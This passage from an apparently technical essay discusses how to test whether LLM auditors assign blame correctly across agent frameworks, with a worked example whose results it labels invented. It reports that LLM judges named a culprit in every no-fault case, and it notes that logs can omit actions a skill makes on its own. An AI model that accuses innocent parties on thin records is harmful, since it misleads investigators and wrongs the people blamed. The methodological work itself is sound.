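The results for accidents without a culprit depend less on how one measures degrees of responsibility. In 300 such cases, Audita never blamed anyone. The judges named someone in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Testers should repeat this with current models, because a company that asks a model to find the culprit in its logs could easily accuse an innocent party.

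Another test covered 74 accidents in which a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered a halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the party that should have ordered the halt as a candidate. An investigator who uses a model as a judge should list everyone who had a duty, not only those who appear in the log.

### A test across agent frameworks

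These benchmarks don't show whether an investigator would reach the same verdict if the contractor had built agent B with different software. Who&When and MP-Bench each draw on two agent systems, while CulpaBench uses one simulated factory and ReplayRCA uses one simulated shop. Who&When Pro covers at least eight frameworks but wasn't designed to run one incident on all of them.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) comes closer to testing whether responsibility is assigned correctly. It places the same faults at the same points in five agent systems by intercepting calls to tools, models, policy checks and other agents. The interceptor can return a corrupted result, overrule a policy check, or send a task to the wrong agent. The benchmark tests whether software can detect and locate these faults, not whether an audit assigns responsibility for them correctly. Others may have gone further,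 but planting faults this way would be a good start for testing audits.

The table lists what a test of responsibility would also need, using the email as an example.

| Requirement | In the email test | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The same incidents on each framework | B skips redaction in both the LangGraph and CrewAI versions | A harder incident makes one framework look worse |
| An independent observer | The testers' own mail server and data service record what they receive | The ground truth inherits gaps in a framework's log |
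| One duty standard, fixed in advance | The employee must open every email before approving it | Verdicts differ because the auditors applied different rules |
| Cases with no culprit | Everyone complies, but the redaction tool misses a sentence | A method that always blames someone goes undetected |
| Withheld fields | The testers remove the approval entry from some records | A method guesses when it should report that it cannot decide |
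| Separate scores for agreement and accuracy | The testers compare the two verdicts with each other and with the truth | Two matching errors count as a success |

The first requirement is hard to meet because agent frameworks give the model different instructions and present tool results differently. B might reword the blocked draft under one framework and give up under the other. The testers could first feed both versions the same pre-written model responses to isolate differences in the records. They could then repeat the test with live models to see how the frameworks affect behaviour.

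The testers should also vary the record format separately from the agent framework. If the LangGraph version writes one format and the CrewAI version another, a difference in verdicts could come from the framework or the format. Testing all four combinations of framework and format separates the two effects.

Putting Aegis, the firewall for tool calls, in front of every agent to make the records comparable would probably raise agreement, but partly because all the records would then omit the same things, such as a call that a skill makes from its own code.

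A group other than the one whose method is being tested should write the duty standard and determine the correct findings. It should publish a digest of both before anyone sees the verdicts, so that nobody can adjust the answers later. With only 100 incidents, an accuracy of 60% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish frameworks whose accuracy differs by a few points.

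### Two records with the same mistakes

The results in the following example are invented and do not describe what LangGraph or CrewAI records. Testers stage five disclosures on both frameworks. Agent A may pass on only the data that the task needs, and Agent B must run the redaction tool and send only what the tool passes. The skill may return only the requested customer's data, and the employee must open each email before approving it. At most one party breaks a duty in each disclosure.

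| Incident | Correct finding | Verdict from the LangGraph record | Verdict from the CrewAI record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B skips the redaction tool | B | B | B |
| 2. The skill returns a second customer's data | The skill's author | B | B |
| 3. The employee approves without opening the email | The employee | The employee | Undecidable |
| 4. The redaction tool misses a sentence about an illness | Nobody | B | B |
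| 5. A passes on an old complaint that the task doesn't need | A | B | A |

Both records list B as the caller of the outside service and omit the skill, which explains the errors in incident 2. Neither stores the redaction tool's output, so the auditor wrongly assumes in incident 4 that B ignored it. Only the LangGraph record shows whether the employee opened the email, and only the CrewAI record shows what A told B.

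Each record leads to the correct finding in two of five incidents, an accuracy of 40%. The verdicts agree in three of five, or 60%, but two of those three shared verdicts are wrong. Most of the agreement is also what chance would produce, because both auditors usually blame B. The LangGraph verdicts blame B in four of five incidents and the CrewAI verdicts in three of five, so the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Kappa is then

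(0.60 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.23

Accuracy is equal for the two records, but the LangGraph record leads to three false accusations and the CrewAI record to two, because in incident 3 the second auditor admits that the record isn't enough to decide the question. Testers should count false accusations separately from undecided cases, since the difference matters to the people accused.

If the two frameworks then adopt a common format with every field that either had before, both records lead to the correct findings in incidents 3 and 5. Agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1, but accuracy is only 60%, because both auditors still blame B in incidents 2 and 4. The testers would find these errors by checking the data service's own log, which shows that the skill requested the second customer's data, and their own copy of the redaction tool's output. Comparing the two records more carefully would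 not reveal the errors.

The testers should also check whether the auditors used the records to reach their correct verdicts in incident 1. They could remove every entry about redaction from both records and ask the auditors again. The right answer would then be "undecidable". An auditor who still blamed B would be guessing, so their earlier correct verdict would not be evidence that they had used the record.
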